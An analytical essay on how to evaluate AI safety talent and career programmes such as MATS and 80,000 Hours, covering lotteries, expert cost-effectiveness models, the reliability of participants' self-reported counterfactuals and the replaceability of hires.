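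The groups were very different from the start. Attendees had 12.9 friends in the movement on average, compared with 4.9 for non-attendees, and had applied for relevant jobs much more recently. Across 20 numerical measures, only the change in donations differed significantly between the groups. Attendees gave A$43 more than before and non-attendees gave A$1,263 less, an apparent benefit of A$1,306. Fodor and Tidmarsh didn't believe this benefit was real, because some non-attendees seem to give once a year, near the end of the Australian tax year in June, and the second survey missed that month. Without three large donors, the gap fell to A$341 and was no longer significant.

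The lack of other effects is evidence against large changes in most attendees' habits and opinions, but not against modest ones. Only 78 people completed both surveys, after about 42% had dropped out. According to an analysis using a tool built by Willem Sleegers, the study had a 22.8% chance of detecting a real difference of 0.2 points on the survey's scales. It would have needed about 200 people in each group to reach the usual 80%. The study also did not measure jobs obtained, which the conference's central organisers said mattered more to them than changes in attitude.

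### Whether a lottery is fair

Fodor and Tidmarsh suggested that a larger conference could randomly admit half of about 60 borderline applicants and pay both halves to complete a follow-up survey. With 30 people in each half, a single lottery would reliably detect only a gap of about 36 percentage points in a yes-or-no outcome, so organisers would need to repeat it at many events. Even so, 100 people admitted by chance can give as precise an estimate as 400 in a regression discontinuity, which compares applicants just above and below an admission threshold.

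Some people think it is unfair to use a lottery to award places that could affect careers. This objection is strongest when a programme can tell who deserves a place, and much weaker for borderline applicants, whose scores are too noisy to rank them reliably. Choosing an applicant who scored 70 over one who scored 69 already depends partly on luck. A programme could announce the lottery before people apply, admit the clearly strongest applicants outright, and tell those who lose the draw that they met the standard.

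MATS also has practical objections. Its mentors are unpaid and choose their own fellows, and Kidd fears that the best mentors would resent having to work with people they hadn't picked. He also thinks time is too short to risk weakening a cohort for a result that would arrive 6 to 18 months later. A lottery limited to applicants a mentor had judged equally acceptable would partly address the first concern. A study of past applicants would avoid both, because the mentors have already made their choices and enough time has passed to see where many of those applicants went.

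## The case for relying on expert judgement

Kidd's objections to a lottery reflect a broader view that formal evaluation is a poor use of time when there may be little left. People who hold this view would rather trust the mentors, programme directors and grantmakers who know the field best.

### A shortage of time

Kidd's median forecast for AGI is only a few years away, so he thinks every cohort matters, and he describes the mood at MATS as a "wartime mentality". He regards the mentors as MATS's main clients and thinks strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows. A trial that gave a top mentor slightly weaker fellows would waste the time of someone MATS can't easily replace.

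The delay before results appear matters for the same reason. The results he cares about most are new research organisations, appointments to leading roles and research that defines a field. If AGI is three years away, waiting 18 months for them would use up half the time MATS has to act on what it learns.

Kidd also doubts that a trial's results would change much. They might help funders compare fellowships with alternatives such as academic grants, but he thinks most of those alternatives already have about as much money as they can use.

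The strength of this argument depends on how much money a study's findings could redirect. Suppose a study costs $200,000 and has a 10% chance of making a funder's spending 20% more effective. If it informs $10 million of grants, the expected gain is $200,000 (10% × 20% × $10 million) and the study breaks even. If it informs $50 million, the expected gain is $1 million. These numbers are invented, but Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, so a small programme has a much better reason not to measure than its funder does.

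Kidd's last objection would apply even if there were plenty of time. These programmes are meant to reduce the risk of catastrophe, which nobody can observe directly in the near term, and the available proxies may mislead. He points out that people in AI safety seriously disagree about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's ratings of their answers, has made AI safer or more dangerous. Some experts would therefore see a graduate who improves that technique as a success while others would see a failure, and counting placements can't show who is right.

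### One friend for life

Bergal's multiplier argument, that recruiting an equally talented friend almost doubles a person's impact, assumes that the recruiter's own work is valuable and that such friends are easy to persuade. If Kidd is right about time, it also assumes that the friend has enough years left to be useful.

Suppose the recruiter has T years of useful work left and spends t of them recruiting. The friend needs s years to become useful. If p is the probability that the effort brings in a friend who would otherwise have stayed out, and q is the friend's yearly output relative to the recruiter's, recruiting is worthwhile when

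p × q × (T − t − s) > t

The table assumes three months of recruiting, a year before the friend is useful, and equal talent (q = 1).

| Years of useful work left | Chance of success needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 2.9% |
| 4 | 9% |
| 2 | 33% |

With a full career ahead, almost any chance of success is enough, but with two years left the recruiter needs to succeed one time in three. Bergal responds to worries about short timelines by arguing that many people, including some university students, start doing useful work within a year of getting involved. She thinks the problem mainly affects programmes for much younger people, such as high school students. If newcomers can still contribute, the table supports her view unless very little time remains. One commenter on her essay guessed that perhaps half of those who start in AI safety over the next year will always lag behind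 AI systems in research ability, which would put q close to zero for research. Another replied that most of the field's impact comes from other things, such as helping people understand what is at stake.

Bergal's evidence for the second premise comes from Coefficient Giving's surveys and from the career stories of people she considers successful. For the first premise, she relies mostly on her own judgement and says she has no rigorous method of comparing direct work with capacity building. When she joined the funder in 2021, she split her time between grants for technical AI safety and capacity building. She came to believe the capacity-building team had several times as much impact, perhaps ten times, and moved to it full-time. She now thinks the options for technical grants have improved significantly, but still considers capacity building massively underrated.

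Few people have done both jobs, so her opinion deserves weight. But it is hard to challenge, because a reader who doubts "several times" can't tell whether to dispute the number of careers changed, the value of each career or the quality of the technical grants available in 2021.

Bergal also quotes four people who know capacity building well but work on other things. Two of them, Julian Hazell and Trevor Levin, are her colleagues at Coefficient Giving. Levin endorses her essay, and Hazell would move a decent number of people out of research and policy and into capacity building. The other two work at Redwood Research and are more qualified in their support:

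- Ryan Greenblatt agrees that the field does too little capacity building, but puts more emphasis on researchers doing some of it alongside their own work.
- Buck Shlegeris thinks such work has gone quite well historically. He didn't know what Bergal's team currently funded, though, and couldn't say how many new hires at research and policy organisations would be able to found or help lead a capacity-building organisation, as she believes many could.

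Shlegeris adds that any rule of thumb that would have led people to avoid working on MATS in its early days has proved wrong. This is a good sign for MATS, but also a reason to be cautious about relying on experts' first impressions of a programme. First impressions of people can be just as unreliable. When a senior researcher looked back at 60 junior AI safety researchers, the average rating of their promise had barely changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points out of ten. The two who did best had initially been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

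Well-informed people can also disagree about whether the work does good at all. Another commenter argued that if DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic count as results of earlier capacity building, the effort has probably done much more harm than good. Bergal replied that anyone who blames it for those companies should also credit it with the movement that worries about catastrophic risks, and that the world would probably be worse off without that movement. Both sides know the history but disagree about what would have happened without the capacity building. Asking more experts would show how opinion is divided without settling who is right.

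### Quality-adjusted research years

Expert judgement is easier to challenge when experts write down each assumption as a number. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and field-building organisation, did this for four programmes aimed at students. Its unit was the "quality-adjusted research year". This is a year of full-time work done now by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them).

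For each participant, the model calculates

research years = s × a × ∫ h(t) r(t) p(t) d(t) k(t) dt

over the 60 years after the programme starts. Here s is a weight for the type of researcher and a is ability. The terms inside the integral are time spent on research (h), relevance of the topic (r), productivity (p), the discount for later work (d) and the chance of still being in AI research (k). CAIS ran the calculation with and without the programme and took the difference as the benefit. It weighted a professor as ten research scientists, and an engineer or PhD student as a tenth of one.

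In CAIS's simplest example, a $200,000 programme supports ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, who would work from year 2 to year 60 and would otherwise have studied something irrelevant to safety. That gives 11.6 research years (10 × 0.02 × 58). But the full model discounts research by 20% for each year it is delayed, which alone would cut the total to about 0.6.

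The estimate for undergraduate research stipends shows how much such choices matter. CAIS added its assumptions in stages.

| Assumptions included so far | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|
| Cost and number of students | 560 |
| Chance of a research career, and in what role | 2,600 |
| Ability and relevance of the topic | 18,000 |
| Productivity, leaving the field and the discount for delay | 340 |

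The final figure corresponds to 17 research years for $50,000. CAIS could base its figures for costs and student numbers on recent runs of the programmes, but it warned that most of the assumptions were second-hand guesses made "following a short moment of thought" and then adjusted for consistency. It also calculated that switching between two plausible views about which research topics matter could change a programme's estimated impact a thousandfold.

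The baselines puzzled readers most. CAIS had compared the student programmes with paying a research scientist $500,000 to work on safety for one year, which it valued at 84 research years. One reader asked how one year of work could be worth 84. CAIS had assumed that the scientist had ten times average ability, worked on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, and would otherwise have done nothing relevant to safety. Multiplying the two tens gives 100, which CAIS then discounted slightly. Another reader couldn't find the tenfold ability in the published code, where every ability setting seemed to be one.

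The ranking depends on these assumptions. The scientist yields 170 research years per $1 million, slightly more than the 140 from a student group at a top university. If the scientist had three times the average ability instead of ten, the figure would drop to about 50, and the student group would look almost three times better.

The model's results didn't simply favour CAIS, which built it, since CAIS's own summer course scored only 19. Readers could also find and change an assumption they disagreed with, which they can't do with an estimate like "several times".

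### $5,500 of benefit per dollar

Coefficient Giving published a more recent estimate in *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (August 2026), after an open call for organisations that help people into high-impact careers. Its staff announced about $13.1 million for 28 organisations and expected each dollar to create about $5,500 of social benefit. They described this estimate as early and uncertain. It is an average weighted by grant size and covers about 85% of the grants.

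The estimate provides little information about AI, because 13 of the grants support moves into any of the funder's priority areas and the other 15 focus on one or two, most often global health and development. Bergal's team oversees the funder's larger AI programmes.

The $5,500 is a measure of benefit, not money that anyone receives. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* defines one unit as the benefit of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, and values a year of healthy life at about 100,000 units. The careers grants would therefore have to produce the equivalent of a year of healthy life for about every $18. The funder normally requires at least 2,000 units per dollar, or a year of healthy life for every $50.

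Hickman (2025), in *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing*, gives the funder's basic formula:

return = benefits per year × years of benefits × chance of success ÷ cost

The benefits that matter from a career change are those to the people helped by the new work, and how many years they last depends on how long the person stays in the job. Suppose a $100,000 grant leads to ten career changes that last five years each, and half of them would have happened anyway. The grant has redirected 25 years of work. To reach 5,500 units per dollar, each of those years must produce 22 million units, equivalent to 220 years of healthy life. An evaluator could check the number of career changes and how long they lasted, but the 22 million would depend on a judgement about what the work achieves.

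The impact of fundraising grants is easier to estimate than that of careers grants. Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* (2025) gives the example of an organisation that spent about $300,000 and raised about $800,000 for effective charities. Staff subtracted 15%, because a survey suggested that this share came from donors who had already encountered effective giving elsewhere, and arrived at $2.27 raised per dollar spent. The survey answers may be wrong, but the amount raised is recorded, whereas the equivalent figure for a careers grant is the value of someone's future work, which can't be looked up.

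In March 2026, five months before publishing the $5,500 figure, the same team listed "How much should we value different types of career shifts?" among its open questions in Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* (2026). The team also wondered whether it was drawn too much towards what is easy to evaluate. Staff had to assume some answer to the first question to estimate a return on careers grants.

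An internal review of about 1,000 predictions by the funder's staff found them fairly accurate but slightly optimistic, according to Hickman. For example, events that staff gave a 40% chance happened about 35% of the time. But a prediction can be scored only if someone later observes the result, so this record doesn't show whether staff value careers correctly.

The team was less accurate about the size of its own field. It had estimated a 25% chance of receiving more than 40 applications, but Coefficient Giving received 474. The team concluded that it had systematically underestimated the field's size and quality, and that many of the best applications came from outside the effective altruism network it knew. Experts who mostly know people in one network may judge them well and still misjudge the field outside it.

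### A 16.2-fold multiplier

High Impact Professionals' estimate for 2025 is easier to break down. Dividing its $2.5 million of counterfactual impact by the multiplier of 16.2 implies a cost of about $154,000. In *Learnings from running programs for busy people*, the charity attributed roughly 10% of its overall impact to giving pledges. If that held in 2025, pledges account for about $250,000 and career changes for the other $2.25 million, or up to $45,000 for each of the 50 or more changes. Halving the value of a career change would lower the multiplier to about 9.

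High Impact Professionals does check some of its inputs. During its latest review, it removed a few previously counted career changes that had never happened. It also adopted Giving What We Can's assumptions about how much pledgers will give. Those assumptions draw on a record of donations, but there is no comparable record for the value of a career change.

The 16.2 is hard to compare with the multiplier of 7 in Giving What We Can's *GWWC's 2025 Impact Evaluation*, which is an estimate of donations to highly effective charities for each dollar spent. Most of the 16.2 probably comes from the value assigned to new jobs. The charity's place on Giving What We Can's website is not an independent check either, since the site's *High Impact Professionals* page states that Giving What We Can does not evaluate individual charities.

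| Estimate | Measured or recorded | Assumed or judged |
|---|---|---|
| CAIS's model of student programmes | Recent costs and student numbers, in part | Chance of a research career, ability, relevance of topics, discount for delay, what students would otherwise do |
| Coefficient Giving's careers grants | Size of grants; applicants' own records of their results | Chance of success, time spent in the new career, value of the work, what would have happened anyway |
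| High Impact Professionals' multiplier | Spending; career changes and pledges | Value of each career change, future donations, what would have happened anyway |

### The funder's unpublished evaluations

Kidd has suggested that Coefficient Giving's private evaluations of MATS may be better than an independent one, because the funder employs most of the best grantmakers and evaluators in AI safety. Critics replied that choosing promising grants and measuring a programme's effects are different skills, and that few people in AI safety have trained in measuring effects. Outsiders can't tell who is right about these evaluations, because they can't see whether the funder used a comparison group or only asked MATS's alumni.

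The funder may have good reasons for keeping them private. One commenter suggested that telling applicants how it made decisions might corrupt the process. Publishing frank criticism could also hurt a programme that is trying to hire. Open Philanthropy avoided some of these problems in its global health and animal welfare work by publishing simplified calculations for four real grants under invented names. That would be harder in AI safety, where readers would recognise a fellowship the size of MATS. The funder could still publish its methods and its average results across several programmes.

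The auditor of the 17 programmes replied to Kidd that a shortage of time is an argument for studying past applicants, since this wouldn't disrupt any cohort. The study would still take some staff time. Another commenter warned that a programme could run it privately and publish only a favourable result. Registering the plan publicly beforehand would make an unpublished result much harder to hide.

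Critics also answered the objection that nobody can observe a reduction in catastrophic risk. A funder evaluating a programme must already have some idea of what a good result looks like, and it can write that down before it sees the data, however complicated the criteria are. For example, it could count a job on a company's safety team fully, count a job elsewhere in the company as zero, and have a panel judge borderline cases. Someone who thinks the safety team does harm can then recalculate with different weights.

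Kidd later clarified that he would prefer an independent analysis by a capable team to one by a programme or its funder, but he doubts that anyone could assemble such a team. It would need people who understand both AI safety strategy and data analysis, and grantmakers in the field already struggle to hire them. This shortage matters most for judging the value of someone's research. Finding out whether a fellowship changed where people work takes much less specialised knowledge, so ordinary evaluators could do that part and leave the rest to a few experts.

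Kidd supports creating a "GiveWell for AI safety", modelled on the charity evaluator that publishes detailed research on the charities it recommends. He said he would fund one himself if doing so weren't an obvious conflict of interest, since the evaluator would presumably assess MATS.

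## How accurate are people's accounts of what would have happened anyway?

A survey can show how many careers a programme redirected only if participants can tell what they would have done without it. People who favour surveys think participants know this better than anyone, because they remember their earlier plans and the offers they turned down, but those who favour comparison groups think participants are mostly guessing. Only one direct check of such accounts exists among the career programmes discussed here. Researchers who study job training have stronger evidence, because they can compare what participants believe with the results of randomised trials.

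### Cotra's second round of questions

Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at what is now Coefficient Giving, asked some of the people behind the top plan changes in 80,000 Hours' 2018 review for more detail on what would have happened without 80,000 Hours. Some described it as playing a significantly smaller role than it was credited with in the review. Cotra estimated that the review had overstated 80,000 Hours' impact in the cases she checked by a factor of two.

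In 2019, 80,000 Hours staff concluded that they had been too optimistic about how easily they could cause a "trajectory change", a lasting change in the direction of someone's career that wouldn't have happened otherwise. The organization called this the most important mistake it found that year. When staff reviewed their old ratings, five cases once rated 100 or more failed the new standard. Those five had totaled at least 500 points, compared with about 2,400 for all the changes recorded in 2017. Staff thought they had made this mistake most often with people who already had ties to effective altruism, since that community often helps people change careers without 80,000 Hours.

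The factor of two is rough, and 80,000 Hours was unsure how far to revise its view. It probably shouldn't be applied to ordinary plan changes. Staff had picked the top cases partly because 80,000 Hours seemed to have made a large difference to them, so the list was likely to include the cases where they had overestimated most. Some of the error may also have come from how staff interpreted people's stories, not from the stories themselves. Cotra's figures still rest on what people told her, so they show that the answer depends on how closely someone asks, but not that the second answer was right.

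The review of the system also found that staff had estimated opportunity cost (the value of the alternatives given up) in a confused way that probably made 80,000 Hours look more cost-effective than it was. Many of the case studies sounded more optimistic than their writers intended. Staff had also misjudged "speed-ups", cases where 80,000 Hours only made a change happen sooner than it would have anyway, because they hadn't properly accounted for the skills and connections people would have gained in the meantime.

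Suppose advice leads someone to start work in AI policy two years early instead of finishing a doctorate first. If the doctorate would have made them 10% more productive for the following ten years, skipping it loses one year's worth of output (10 × 0.1). The net gain is then one year of work, though an evaluator might credit the adviser with two.

80,000 Hours made its case studies stricter in response but expected some problems to remain. Rating the top cases still required many judgement calls, and staff didn't know how well their simpler count of plan changes tracked the most valuable ones.

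### Where the errors come from

The most obvious source of error is wanting to please. Someone who has had free advice from a charity, and knows the charity needs good results to raise money, may overstate its role. People also like to think they spent their time well. A fellow who moved to another country for a three-month programme has a reason to believe it mattered, even when answering an anonymous form.

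Hindsight can distort people's answers even when they have nobody to please. *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?* (Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, 2006) describes a 1984 experiment in which Michael Conway and Michael Ross randomly assigned psychology students to a three-week study skills class or a waiting list. The class had no significant effect on grades, but the students who took it reported more improvement than those who waited. Both groups rated their current skills about the same. The difference arose because the students who took the class remembered their old skills as worse than they had said at the time. Similarly, someone who now works in AI safety may remember being less interested in it before a fellowship than they were.

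People also don't know what their alternatives were. A participant knows that a course led to a job, but not whether a friend would have suggested the same field six months later or whether another fellowship would have accepted them. This could bias their answers in either direction. Someone who was sure they would have found their own way might have given up after a few rejections. 80,000 Hours' experience suggests that people in a well-connected community are more likely to make the opposite mistake and underestimate their chances of finding another way, because many other routes were open to them.

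The last problem is non-response, which can bias a survey even when every answer is accurate. 80,000 Hours removed the newsletter sign-up from its homepage in April 2019, and new subscriptions fell by about 40% for roughly eight months. It later realised that the removal might have harmed its impact evaluation, because people who change their plans are much more likely to fill in its survey if they get the newsletter.

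In a hypothetical example, 100 new readers change career and 60 of them subscribe. Half of the subscribers answer the survey, but only 10% of the other 40 do, so the organisation learns of 34 changes. If subscriptions fall by 40%, to 36, it learns of only about 24. Reported changes fall by more than a quarter, although just as many people change career.

### "Possibly" and "probably"

Programmes can lose further information by combining different answers when they report them. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 78% of those who answered said their publication had "possibly" or "probably" depended on the programme. If "possibly" means a 20% chance and "probably" means 80%, the number of publications that depended on MATS could vary almost fourfold, according to how many people gave each answer.

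| How the 78 of every 100 respondents answered | Publications expected to depend on MATS |
|---|---|
| All said "possibly" | 16 |
| Half said each | 39 |
| All said "probably" | 62 |

Publishing the two groups separately would remove most of this uncertainty, but some would remain because people mean different things by words like "possibly". If those who said "possibly" meant a 40% chance, the figure in the top row would be 31.

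MATS's questions about timing are easier to interpret. In the same survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Two alumni who went on to lead organisations have also described what they think would have happened without MATS. Marius Hobbhahn has said that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, would not exist. Jesse Hoogland thinks the research agenda at Timaeus would probably have come about anyway, but that MATS probably sped it up by more than a year. Hobbhahn may well be right, but Hoogland's answer is more useful to an evaluator because it includes both a likelihood and a length of time.

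### What job trainees believed and what the trial found

The largest test of such beliefs comes from a US programme under the Job Training Partnership Act, which offered people on low incomes training and help finding work. In the late 1980s, researchers randomly assigned 20,601 applicants at 16 sites, usually giving each a two-thirds chance of a place. About 18 months later, they asked those who had taken part whether the programme had helped them get a job or do better in one.

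Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2012), in a presentation with the same title as their earlier paper, set the answers beside the trial's results.

| Group | Said the programme helped | Effect on earnings over 18 months | Effect on the share who had any job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men aged 22 and over | 63% | +$538 | +3 points |
| Women aged 22 and over | 65% | +$751 | +3 points |
| Men aged 16 to 21 | 67% | −$777 | +1 point |
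| Women aged 16 to 21 | 72% | −$45 | +4 points |

Older women were the only group whose earnings clearly rose, but they were less likely than either of the younger groups to say the programme had helped. Four groups are too few to establish a pattern, so Smith and colleagues also split the sample by schooling, ethnicity, site and other traits. They still found no consistent relationship between people's beliefs and the programme's effects. In one further analysis, beliefs and effects matched well among older women but went in opposite directions among young men.

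The programme also helped far fewer people than the number who believed it had helped them. Smith and colleagues estimate that it improved employment for at most a few percent of participants, assuming it didn't get some people into work while keeping others out. Even among participants who earned nothing in the whole 18 months, more than half said it had helped.

Smith and colleagues think participants relied on shortcuts. People were more likely to credit the programme if they had received its more expensive kinds of training, if they had a job, or if they earned more than before. Comparing earnings before and after is especially misleading, because people tend to apply for training after their earnings have fallen, and those earnings would probably have recovered anyway. Similarly, many applicants to AI safety fellowships have already decided to change career, so comparing their lives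 before and after would show a large change whatever the fellowship did.

However, participants may have been right if they were thinking of better working conditions, or of benefits they expected later, which the trial didn't measure. Smith and colleagues can't rule this out. Even so, participants' answers would still mislead a funder who wants to know whether a programme moved people into jobs.

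These results also make it hard to correct a survey with a standard discount. The job-training answers had no steady relationship to the real effects, so halving every figure would leave the ranking of programmes just as unreliable. A discount like that would work if every programme overstated its effect by a factor of two. If AI safety fellows use the same shortcuts, surveys will favour programmes that are long, expensive and good at picking people who would have succeeded anyway.

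*Are Participants Good Evaluators?* (Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, 2021) repeated the test with two more randomised trials. One evaluated the National Supported Work Demonstration, which gave jobs with extra support to people such as school dropouts and former prisoners. Researchers had asked participants whether the programme had prepared them for a regular job, and their answers again had essentially no relationship to its effects.

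The other trial, of a welfare reform in Connecticut called Jobs First, produced a modest positive relationship, mainly among older participants. The reform set time limits on benefits, and the survey asked people whether they agreed that the limit made them go to work sooner. Smith and colleagues suspect this wording helped because the question was about one specific thing that was largely in the person's control. The result is encouraging for programmes like MATS that mainly aim to speed people up, although it is a single case and the reform differed from job training in other ways.

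### More favourable results

Mueller and colleagues have had better results by asking people to rate themselves twice, once as they are now and once as they think they would be without the programme. The difference between the two ratings is the estimated effect.

*Treatment Effect Estimation Using Self-Estimated Counterfactuals Under Varying Conditions* (Mueller and Gaus, 2018) tested this in 40 small randomised trials with 800 people recruited online in Germany. In each trial, ten people watched a seven-minute video about organ donation and ten did not. Everyone rated either their knowledge of the subject or their attitudes to it on a seven-point scale, and the viewers also estimated what their ratings would have been without the video.

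The viewers' estimates were close to the experimental results. On average, Mueller and Gaus found that the self-estimated effect was 0.12 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's ratings vary) smaller than the effect found by comparing viewers with non-viewers, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 smaller to 0.08 larger. The viewers therefore showed no clear tendency to exaggerate. Accuracy didn't depend noticeably on their education, or on whether the two ratings were next to each other in the questionnaire.

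How far this result applies to careers depends on why the viewers were so accurate. They had watched the video minutes earlier, so they could remember what they had known before it. Someone asked about a fellowship two years later has to imagine how those two years would have gone without it. Mueller and Gaus found in earlier work that people estimated effects on their attitudes more accurately than effects on their behaviour. They attribute the difference to the many other things that influence behaviour, and a career change has at least as many causes.

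How much an error matters also depends on the size of the effect. The video raised people's ratings of their own knowledge by 1.27 standard deviations, so an error of 0.32 would hardly matter. It changed attitudes by only 0.32 standard deviations, so the same error could hide the whole effect.

Two studies that asked about work gave conflicting results. The economist Pamela Jakiela and colleagues found that participants in randomised job programmes in Nairobi had very accurate beliefs about how the programmes affected the kind of work people did. McKenzie, in *Can business owners form accurate counterfactuals?*, studied a business-plan competition whose winners received an average of $50,000 each. He asked entrants to estimate their chance of running a firm, their number of employees and their sales if their result had been reversed. Winners overestimated how much the prize had helped them,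 and the answers didn't correctly show which groups had benefited most.

### Asking better questions

McKenzie's results show that asking for a probability doesn't guarantee an accurate answer, but it does at least produce a number that evaluators can check. Smith and colleagues propose asking participants for the percent chance that they would have a job today if they hadn't taken part. Suppose 60% of a fellowship's participants now work in AI safety, and all participants, including the other 40%, put their chance of doing so without the fellowship at 45% on average. The implied effect is 15 percentage points, which evaluators could compare directly with the result of a threshold study or a lottery. 80,000 Hours could also add up the probabilities people give it, instead of counting everyone with at least a 30% chance of otherwise doing something else.

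Smith and colleagues also propose asking participants to imagine 100 people like themselves who were accepted onto the programme just before it was cancelled, and to estimate how many would be employed today. People may find it easier to be realistic about others than about themselves. Their answers would still depend on who they think counts as similar to them, and a participant who has met only successful applicants may guess too high.

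Programmes can avoid hindsight bias by asking participants about their plans beforehand as well as afterwards, so that nobody has to recall them later. BlueDot did a simple version of this by using application forms to separate people who already wanted to work on AI safety from those who didn't. A programme could also ask every applicant how likely they are to be working in the field in 18 months if they are rejected. Comparing the rejected applicants' answers with what they went on to do would show how accurate such forecasts are.

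For example, suppose rejected applicants forecast, on average, a 30% chance of working in AI safety without the programme, but 40% of them ended up doing so. Admitted applicants had forecast 45%. If they were too pessimistic by the same amount, the true figure for them is 55%. If 65% of them now work in AI safety, the programme's effect is 10 percentage points, not the 20 their own forecasts implied. Applicants might change their forecasts if they thought these affected their chances of admission, so the programme should collect the forecasts separately and not show them to the people who select applicants.

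An independent interviewer can reduce people's wish to please and, as Cotra did, press them about their alternatives. An outside researcher who doesn't reveal which programme commissioned the interviews would be better than a funder's employee, since many people in the field hope for grants from that funder. The interviewer could also ask what else the person had applied for, who else was advising them and what they would have done the following month. Those answers give an evaluator more to check than a general statement that the programme was crucial.

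### What no wording can repair

Participants never knew some of the facts an evaluator needs, and better questions can't draw them out. An applicant who accepted the first fellowship that offered a place doesn't know whether a second would have offered one too. Employers and other programmes may know more, so an evaluator has to ask them as well. Better wording also doesn't help with people who never reply, although a shorter survey or a payment might persuade more of them to respond.

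Testing a survey question against a comparison group can show how accurate answers are on average, but not whether a particular person's answer is right. If participants overestimate by ten points on average, an evaluator can subtract ten points from the average in the next survey of a similar programme. With several hundred participants, the remaining individual errors largely cancel out. They don't cancel out if most of a programme's claimed impact comes from five careers, as it might with 80,000 Hours' highest ratings, because one mistaken account could then change the total by a fifth or more.

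## Does a placement add a worker or replace one?

An evaluator who knows that a fellowship turned a software engineer into a government adviser may still not know whether the government is better advised, because the department might otherwise have hired someone who would have done the job just as well. The replacement is whoever would have held the post if the person placed had not.

Over a year, the value a programme adds through one placement is

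value added = c × (w − r) + s

Here c is the chance that the programme caused the hire, w is the value of the person's work in the post, r is the value of the replacement's work, and s is the value of filling the post sooner, to the extent that the programme caused this.

Suppose the placed person's work is worth 100 units a year, the runner-up's would have been worth 90, and there is a 50% chance that the programme caused the hire. If the runner-up could have started on the same day, the programme adds 5 units a year on average (0.5 × 10), but a placement count records a full success. The result depends heavily on what the employer would otherwise have done.

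| Without this hire (all numbers invented) | Value added in the first year |
|---|---|
| A runner-up worth 90 starts at once | 5 |
| A runner-up worth 90 starts after three more months of searching | 16 |
| A runner-up worth 50 starts at once | 25 |
| Nobody fills the post that year | 50 |
| Someone worth 110, whom the employer had underrated, starts at once | −5 |

In the second row, the delay would have meant losing 22.5 units of the runner-up's work, and the programme gets half the credit for avoiding it. That credit is larger than the 10-unit difference between the runner-up and the new hire over two years.

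80,000 Hours popularised this reasoning and then partly retracted it. Its early example was a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations, most of which another surgeon would otherwise have done. In 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), Benjamin Todd wrote that the organisation had sometimes presented a misleadingly simple version, in which the direct impact of taking a job is typically near zero. He apologised because this may have put people off jobs at high-impact organisations. He argued that the impact can be larger because the employer might find nobody else at the same salary, the top candidate might be much better than the next, and the displaced person can do useful work elsewhere. He advised readers to ask the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them.

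### How good is the runner-up?

A post with hundreds of applicants may still lack a good runner-up, as a simulation in 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) shows. If ability follows a normal distribution, as height roughly does, the gap between the best two applicants shrinks as more people apply and levels off at about 0.3 standard deviations. If it follows a log-normal distribution, as income roughly does, a few people are far better than the rest, and the gap can grow with the number of applicants because a larger pool is more likely to include one of them.

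80,000 Hours was very unsure which distribution fits real jobs. It suspected that differences at the top are large in academic research, but it had seen evidence that output is normally distributed even among doctors. The gap between the last person hired and the next applicant is smaller when an employer hires several people at once. In the log-normal simulation, the difference between the tenth and eleventh applicants was a twentieth of that between the top two.

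Employers also measure ability imperfectly, so part of the winner's apparent lead is luck. If hiring scores have a correlation of 0.5 with later performance and both are normally distributed, an applicant who leads by 0.3 standard deviations on the score would on average lead by only 0.15 standard deviations in the job.

The best direct evidence comes from employers' estimates. In Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey*, 25 attendees at a meeting of effective altruism leaders estimated how much money would make up for hiring their second choice instead of their first, or for leaving the post empty.

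| Average estimate | Junior post | Senior post |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from hiring the second choice | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Loss from leaving the post empty | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| First loss as a share of the second | 33% | 31% |

On these averages, the runner-up would be worth about 67 units instead of 90, and the placement in the example would add about 16 units a year instead of 5. Taken literally, these averages mean that employers would be as happy with their first choice working a little over three days a week as with their second choice working five, which is hard to believe of most junior posts. An empty post also saves a salary, which respondents may have subtracted from the value of filling the post. If they subtracted a junior salary of $100,000, the loss from hiring the second choice would be about 24% of the work's full value instead of 33%.

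The respondents had half an hour for the whole survey, and some found these questions too difficult. Their answers typically varied by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and a few high ones raised the averages. The median loss from hiring the second choice was $50,000 for a junior post and $225,000 for a senior one. The sample also covered effective altruism organisations in general, so it is weak evidence about government departments or AI companies.

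An employer may also overlook how much each candidate cares about the risks of advanced AI, which is the difference that matters most to a funder. At an AI safety organisation, the runner-up probably cares about the same risks as the person hired, but in a ministry, the runner-up might be an equally good civil servant with no interest in advanced AI. Choosing between them would make no difference to the ministry, but it would make a large one to a funder who wants someone there to take those risks seriously.

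### What 80,000 Hours learned from employers

None of the 17 programmes in the 2026 audit had published evidence on whether someone equally good would otherwise have filled the posts its participants took. 80,000 Hours has come closest to providing this, because its job board and headhunting service deal with employers directly.

80,000 Hours surveyed 91 possible employers for its 2026 update and learned of about 181 new placements through its job board. Among the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, about 20.8% of top candidates came through the board. Employers' median satisfaction was 8 out of 10, the same as in 2024, although the board was sending them more weak applicants than before.

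The 20.8% shows that the board reaches people employers take seriously. But these employers found nearly four other top candidates for each one from the board, so many of them may have had a good alternative. An average can't show how many, because one employer might have had five excellent finalists while another had a single good candidate and would otherwise have restarted its search. Some of the board's candidates would also have seen the vacancy elsewhere.

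80,000 Hours thinks its records may understate the number of job-board placements by up to a factor of three, because people report them late or not at all. Even so, counting each recorded placement as one added worker could overstate the board's effect. If the true number of placements were three times the recorded one but each added only a tenth of a worker, the board would have added three workers for every ten recorded placements.

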